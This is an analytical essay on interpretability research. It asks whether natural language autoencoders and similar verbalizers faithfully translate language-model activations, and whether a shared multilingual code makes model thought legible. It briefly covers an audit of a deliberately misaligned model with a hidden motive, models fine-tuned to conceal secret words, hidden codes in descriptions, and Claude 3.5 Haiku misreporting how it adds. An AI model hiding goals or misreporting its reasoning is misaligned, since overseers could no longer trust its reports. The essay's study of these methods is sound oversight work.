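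The 60.2% figure may make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's description as true, but many details in such descriptions are false. When the original claim and its replacement are both false, even a perfect judge has no reason to prefer the original. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, not about the model's reasoning. The small angle for a changed claim doesn't depend on which version is true, so it is better evidence that single claims have little effect on the reconstructor's output.

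### Restating the input

A verbalizer could also get a good score by summarising the text the model has just read. The warm start trains it on a very similar task. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, losing about 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the score comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Denamganaï also cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues in which the original text alone was enough to solve existing tests of verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their own tests.

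Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model only partly answers this objection. Automated investigators discovered the model's hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. The motive wasn't stated in the conversations or in the NLA's training text. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it might have drawn the motive from its own parameters instead of from the activation.

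Experiments with fine-tuned copies of a model avoid both problems. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a verbalizer trained on the original model to three copies that other researchers had trained to conceal different secret words. The paper reports that the verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy for the same input text. A summary of the text can't explain the differences, and the verbalizer had never been exposed to the copies' changed parameters.

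Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers vectors that no text had produced. They combined the activations for three words, as in

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

and checked whether the description contained the word that completes the analogy, here "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 combinations, it did so 80–87% of the time when they took the activations at the words themselves. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They still named the target 77–82% of the time in cases where the activation for the third word alone never brought it up. A verbalizer might complete some familiar analogies by itself, but it has to read the three words' contributions from the vector to do so.

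In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closest to replying directly to the critics. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper. The two asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, from nine options, as well as the age group of bloggers and the period when books were written. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

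This suggests that Qwen's activations contain information that the model doesn't use when asked directly. The information is also in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. The native-language result shows that activations for English text can retain traces of the writer's first language, which a summary of the essay's subject would probably omit.

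Verbalizers therefore do more than repeat the input, although a summary of the input may still account for much of their reconstruction score. Researchers can use tests with secret words or combined vectors, but not a high reconstruction score, to check whether a verbalizer does more than summarize the input.

### Whether a good score supports each claim

In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the score depends on individual claims. If r is the reconstruction score of a description, the effect of one claim is

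effect = r(original description) − r(description with that claim changed)

Dingeto measured the effect of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims had an effect above 0.05 (4.2% had one above 0.02, and 1.6% above 0.10). The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on any one fact.

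The 2% is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Some specific facts may also be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered them with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. A model can look up details at earlier tokens, so a single activation may not contain everything the model is using. In that case, the method misses details because it reads one token at a time, not because English can't express them.

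Dingeto also found the hidden codes that the French test was meant to detect, but in small models trained on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. All five ordinary training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on it much less, but both could still use true claims. Denamganaï looked for such a code in the Qwen NLA by having another model paraphrase the descriptions. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, which is evidence against a code in the choice of words. Like the French test, paraphrasing could miss a code that uses concepts. Having a separately trained reconstructor read the descriptions would be a better check.

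Zhang and Turner tested whether training for reconstruction would correct false descriptions. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one warm-started on the usual summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions fit the text.

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
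| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but nearly all of the second NLA's claims remained false, and the first NLA's claims became less accurate. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction score doesn't favor true claims, though it comes from one fairly small model and a small training set.

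Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. False statements may remain because they still help the reconstructor. For instance, Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token still reached 0.67. False details may also vary with the subject in ways the reconstructor can learn.

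Some evidence supports the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject, and that true claims are usually the closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call reconstruction only a weak check on single claims.

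Bazzani and Mossing tried to correct false claims directly. For the last 50 steps of training, they had another model reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalise false ones. This substantially improved accuracy without clearly harming most other abilities. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method also can't directly reward true claims about a model's plans or beliefs, because they can't be checked against the text.

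In experiments, longer training of an NLA could make its descriptions less useful even while reconstruction improved. For example, descriptions of activations from mathematics problems got better at naming a plausible technique during the first 100 training steps and then got worse. A user would therefore need to test an NLA on the kind of claim that matters to them rather than rely on its reconstruction score.

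### Reading one model with another's verbalizer

If different models represent meaning in ways that can be aligned, a verbalizer for one model might be able to describe another's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one small Qwen model to describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models, with an adapter to convert the vectors. The descriptions recovered a good deal of information, but a model generally described its own activations better.

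A smaller experiment did this with released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. It used 1,000 sentences to fit and test a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen to layer 41 of Gemma. On the held-out sentences, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's own. The map could stretch the space as well as rotate it, and using only a rotation made the final descriptions clearly less similar.

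The inputs were 45 feature directions from a sparse autoencoder for Qwen, on subjects such as war, music and cooking. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, had already noticed that verbalizers sometimes give sensible descriptions of such directions, although they can't explain why. Qwen's verbalizer described each feature directly, and Gemma's described the mapped version. An embedding model then measured how similar the two descriptions were:

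lift = similarity to Qwen's description of the same feature − average similarity to its descriptions of the other features

The average lift was 0.16. Blending the mapped vector with an average Gemma activation, to make it more like the vectors the verbalizer was trained to describe, raised the average lift to 0.21. Gemma's descriptions therefore retained some of the features' meaning. But the features covered very different subjects, so a description could achieve a positive lift by getting only the general subject right.

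One feature was labeled "food and recipes", and Gemma's verbalizer described it as about cooking mushrooms. The map might have shifted the meaning, or the verbalizer might have invented the detail, as verbalizers often do even with their own model's activations. Without the label or Qwen's own description for comparison, a reader would have thought the feature was about mushrooms.

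## Whether a shared code makes a model's thought translatable

If a model turns every language into one internal code, people might need only one dictionary to read its thinking. Several researchers hope for something like this. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a tool for translating activations into text would make a model's internal state "directly legible", a phrase Witkam also used about Esperanto.

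Getting from a shared code to a readable one takes four premises:

1. Inputs in different languages pass through the same internal states.
2. Those states carry the thinking that people want to read.
3. A human language can express their content at a tolerable length.
4. Researchers can find a translator and detect its errors.

Most of the evidence on multilingual models concerns only the first premise, which could be true of a model even if none of the others were.

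### One set of states for many languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for internal states shared across languages. This Anthropic study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with English ones for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Swapping a third group of features changed the output language but not the question the model answered.

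The match was imperfect. The synonym edit needed six times the features' normal strength, and only 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts.

Two earlier findings count against this premise: models often fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another, and their middle layers keep traces of the source language. But a translator can still work if the model's states differ between languages in ways the translator can learn to ignore, such as by a constant offset. This argument is stronger for French than for a language with little training text, whose vectors may lie outside the range the translator was trained on.

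Where a model does use a shared code, its thought is easier to translate. A label that researchers have checked in one language also applies in others, as the "synonym" label did, so they don't need a separate set of labels for each language. A state that stays the same when the input is translated has lost most of the original wording, so a description of it is more likely to concern the meaning.

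### Whether those states carry the reasoning

A readable state is of little use if the model's decisions depend on something else. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model is ready to put into words and asked what else it uses them for. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an activation h in layer l would change the last layer, at the same position and later ones:

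J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

p = softmax(W_U J h)

The second formula leaves out the normalisation. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts and is meant to separate the words a state generally makes the model likely to produce from those it is about to produce. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

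The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that a small number of these directions can make up, with positive weights. The limit matters because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so enough directions together could make up almost any activation. But a list of thousands of weighted tokens would be a poor translation.

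With its J-space suppressed, the model could still produce fluent text, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is good evidence that a model uses the states it can report in much of its deliberate reasoning.

The same experiment shows that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary on the work, describes a case in which the model seems to use the fact that a text is in Spanish in two ways. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for report and flexible reasoning. The intervention disrupts only the second. Someone reading only the reportable states could therefore miss a process that still affects the output.

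Arithmetic provides a clearer case. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. It has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its output stated that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

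The model's own account was therefore not a translation of its activations. Two sentences of English are enough to describe the parallel method, so the account failed because the model misreported the method, not because words can't express it.

Finding those two sentences took a lot of work. The researchers plotted each feature's activity over 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of that volume, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Describing that activation as "an academic reference, about to give the year" would be true but would leave out the addition.

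Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another addition method, which represents numbers as positions on several circles. To add 6 and 8, the model finds the sum on circles of length 2 (giving 0), 5 (giving 4) and 10 (giving 4). These results determine only the last digit, so the model has to find the size of the answer another way. English can describe this method too, though a formula or a drawing describes it better.

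### Fitting the content into words

If a model literally thought in English, its thoughts would be easy to express in English. A language-agnostic code could be harder to read, because training rewards good predictions rather than legibility, so the code may not be expressible in any human language.

One reply is that if a model can say something in French, Chinese and Swahili, then each of those languages can express it, so at least that part of a shared code should be possible to put into words. Another is that a code can be easy to read in English without being English. For example, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's middle-layer features are multilingual but connect most directly to English output words.

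Neither reply covers ideas that no person has had. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect the difference to grow as machines surpass people. They accept that existing words might describe any machine concept, but the description could be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but couldn't easily form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". They propose coining new words for machine concepts.

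Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn unfamiliar concepts, but it is weaker evidence that words can express them, because a player might learn a pattern from positions without being able to state it.

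Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, go further. They argue that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. One of their arguments is about counting. If a model's internal state can take N values, there are

2^N

ways to divide those values into two groups, and each division is a possible distinction. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has N = 2^65,536. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, has at most 2^24,000 versions. Almost all of the possible distinctions therefore have no one-page description.

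This shows less than it seems to, because most of these divisions are arbitrary and the model doesn't use them, as Pierucci and colleagues themselves point out. A pocket calculator also has far more possible divisions of its states than anyone could describe, yet people understand calculators well. A model's parameters compute any distinction it does use, so a finite description of that distinction exists, although it could be as long as the parameters themselves. The important question is whether a much shorter description would do, and counting the possible divisions doesn't answer it.

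One philosophical objection is that the idea of an untranslatable code makes no sense. Milco, in *initial thoughts on mechanistic interpretability*, connects the interpretation of models to Donald Davidson's attack on the idea of mutually untranslatable languages. Davidson argued, roughly, that if we couldn't translate any of a creature's noises, we would have no reason to call them a language. Pierucci and colleagues answer that researchers can find a structure in a neural network's activations, change it and observe a reliable effect on the output, which gives them a reason to call the structure a representation before anyone knows what it means.

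They give three signs of a xeno-representation: it appears reliably across contexts, changing it has consistent effects, and attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results. One of their examples, all hypothetical, is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. "A reversed expectation" comes close to describing all four, but the model might be using something more exact.

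The third sign is the weakest because it depends on how good the descriptions are. A verbalizer that invents details will give unstable descriptions even of an ordinary concept, and current tools could easily make this kind of mistake. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they can't interpret the "error nodes" that stand for whatever their features miss. Those errors could contain concepts that nobody has words for, or familiar ones that the method failed to capture.

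### What parallel sentences can't test

The evidence for a shared code comes largely from parallel sentences and translated words. These pairs cover only what both languages can express, so they cannot test whether a model also represents something that no human language expresses.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, one for what the sentence says, one for its language, and one for a distinction that nobody has words for. An English sentence might give (1, 3, 2) and its French translation (1, −3, 2). Once we subtract each language's offset, the two vectors match, and we'd attribute the match to the sentences' shared meaning, although the third number contributed to it. If the French vector were (1, −3, −2) instead, the mismatch would look like noise. Either way, we wouldn't learn that the third number stands for anything. To test that, we'd need two sentences that differ only in that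 distinction, and nobody would know how to write them.

Finding that translations get similar vectors can't show that a model's whole code is translatable, because the test only includes languages that people already speak, however many are added.

Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about methods in general. A probe needs labelled examples, and a steering vector needs a contrast that a researcher can state. Sparse autoencoders don't start from labels, but researchers usually judge the results by whether people can label them. Interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts, perhaps partly because those are the ones its methods can find. A simpler explanation is that models learn mostly from human writing, so their concepts may be mostly human. Both explanations predict the same findings from methods that start with human concepts.

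A better test would start from what a translator leaves out. If ĥ is the activation that a natural language autoencoder rebuilds from its description of h, the remainder is

r = h − ĥ

If removing r changes the model's behaviour, an experimenter could take the remainder from a run on a French sentence and add it to ĥ in a run on the English translation. If the French remainder restored the behaviour as well as the English one did, the two languages would share something that the description had missed. The experimenter could then allow longer descriptions. If the remainder shrank steadily as the descriptions got longer, the original ones were probably too short. If it stayed the same size and still affected the model's behaviour, it would be the best candidate for shared content that words can't express, though the translator might just be poor.

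### Models that reason in vectors

Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, so at least part of their thinking passes through a human language. Some newer designs remove this requirement. In Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the design is called Coconut. An ordinary model chooses a token from its final activation h and reads that token as its next input. Coconut skips the choice of a token:

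next input = h

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold thousands of times more, although a model probably can't use most of that capacity. Hao and colleagues found that a single vector could encode several possible next steps, which lets the model explore alternatives instead of committing to one. Their method, Coconut, did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search.

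English can describe several alternatives at once, as in "either left or right, and left looks better", but the description can get long. If a problem branches three ways at each of four steps, there are 81 paths, and a faithful description would have to include how promising each one looked. Coconut therefore challenges the claim that descriptions can be short more than the claim that they are possible. It also suggests that making reasoning readable can hurt performance, since the model did worse on these problems when forced to write each step.

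A related method, CODI, keeps a closer connection to text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as training a model that reasons in vectors to match, at particular steps, the internal states of a model that reasons in writing. The written steps could then serve as rough translations of the vectors. But the training matches the two models only at those steps, and the vectors can still hold other information.

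By contrast, Meta's Large Concept Model, the subject of *The Future of AI* (2025), is designed so that each step can be decoded. It represents a whole sentence as one vector and predicts the vector of the next sentence. A separate multilingual encoder turns sentences into vectors, and a matching decoder turns the predicted vectors into text in the user's chosen language. This is the closest modern counterpart to DLT, which used Esperanto instead of vectors.

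Every step in this design can be decoded into text, but the text may not contain all of the model's reasoning. To get from one sentence vector to the next, the model uses ordinary layers, whose activations the decoder doesn't receive. The model can also predict a vector that no real sentence would produce. The decoder will still output a sentence for it, and the reader can't tell from that sentence that anything is missing.

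### Finding a translator and catching its mistakes

Detecting errors requires a standard for a correct translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) faced this problem in *Translating Neuralese* with small networks that learned to cooperate in games by sending each other vectors, which they called "neuralese". Nobody spoke both neuralese and English, and there were no parallel sentences to learn from.

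They compared two standards for a correct translation. It should either give the listener the same belief about the speaker's situation as the original message, or make the listener do the same thing. In their example, the speaker sees a large shape with few sides, a large hexagon, or a small shape with many sides, and the listener has to pull a lever for "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many".

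| Translation of "hexagon" | What the listener believes | Is the lever right? |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | The hexagon or the small shape, equally likely | Half the time |
| "few" | The large shape with few sides | Always |

The word that gets the right action is false. Andreas and colleagues chose the standard of matching beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them. For a message z, let β(z) be the probabilities that a listener should assign to the speaker's possible situations. The mismatch between z and a translation z′ is

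q(z, z′) = average of Σ β(z) log(β(z) / β(z′))

where the sum runs over the situations and the average over the contexts in which the message occurs. In the example, the mismatch is log 2 for "many" and infinite for "few". They also proved that a listener who acts sensibly on a translation with mismatch D loses at most √(2D) of a possible reward of 1. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound allows the listener to lose everything.

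The method worked only modestly on a harder task, in which two simulated cars had to avoid colliding. Given the translated messages and two possible situations, a model of a human listener identified the network's real situation 57% of the time. It was right 50% of the time with random translations and 77% with real human messages.

The difference between the two standards matters for reading LLMs because matching effects are much easier to check than matching beliefs. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* presents models that learn a new word for a concept and then describe the concept in English. The researchers test the description by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaves the same way. A description could pass this test and still be false, as "few" was. Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning something harmful needs the standard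 of matching beliefs.

LLMs have one advantage over neuralese because researchers can pair any activation with the human-language text that produced it. But that text can't confirm a claim about the model's plans or conclusions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner consider a description implausible if it says that a baking recipe is about dogs, but they don't call it false because they can't rule out that the model was computing something about dogs.

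The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even complete evidence would not single out one correct translation, because there is no fact about which translation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language, a rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist can say "gavagai?" on other occasions and note whether the speaker agrees. But "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" fit all the answers equally well, because one is never present without the other. The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer still wouldn't decide between the two translations, because the words the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

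*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who study a model to Quine's linguist. *Concept Alignment* (2024) concludes from Quine that a chatbot's fluent use of our words doesn't show that it has our concepts, and that we should look for a common conceptual structure instead.

Engineers have evidence that the linguist lacked, because they can record every activation and change any of them. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with those for "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This result also fits the label "about to say Austin". An experimenter could test between the two labels by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city. If the answer changed to Los Angeles, "about to say Austin" would be the wrong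 label.

Quine wouldn't have accepted this as a refutation. In his view, translation remains undecided even given "the whole truth about nature", which would include every activation and the result of every intervention. Sceptics can keep both translations by changing how they translate other expressions, as with "is the same as". Noam Chomsky replied that evidence leaves every scientific theory undecided in this way, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees and tables. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

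For anyone trying to read a model's thoughts, the practical problem seems more serious than the philosophical one. Interventions can rule out the rival readings that matter, such as "Texas" and "about to say Austin", but someone has to devise an experiment for each one. A verbalizer produces several claims for every token, and most of them barely affect its reconstruction score. Researchers can therefore detect errors in a few important claims, but not in a complete log of a model's thoughts.

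Quine accepted that translation works in practice, because the linguist assumes that the speaker is a rational person who, like the linguist, thinks in terms of rabbits rather than rabbit parts. That assumption is safe for another human being, but whether a model shares our concepts is part of what the translation was supposed to find out. Hewitt and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, using the example of the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers found in a language model and named after the human concept it roughly tracked. They would have preferred a new word, as a reminder that the model's concept probably differs from ours in ways that nobody has yet worked out.
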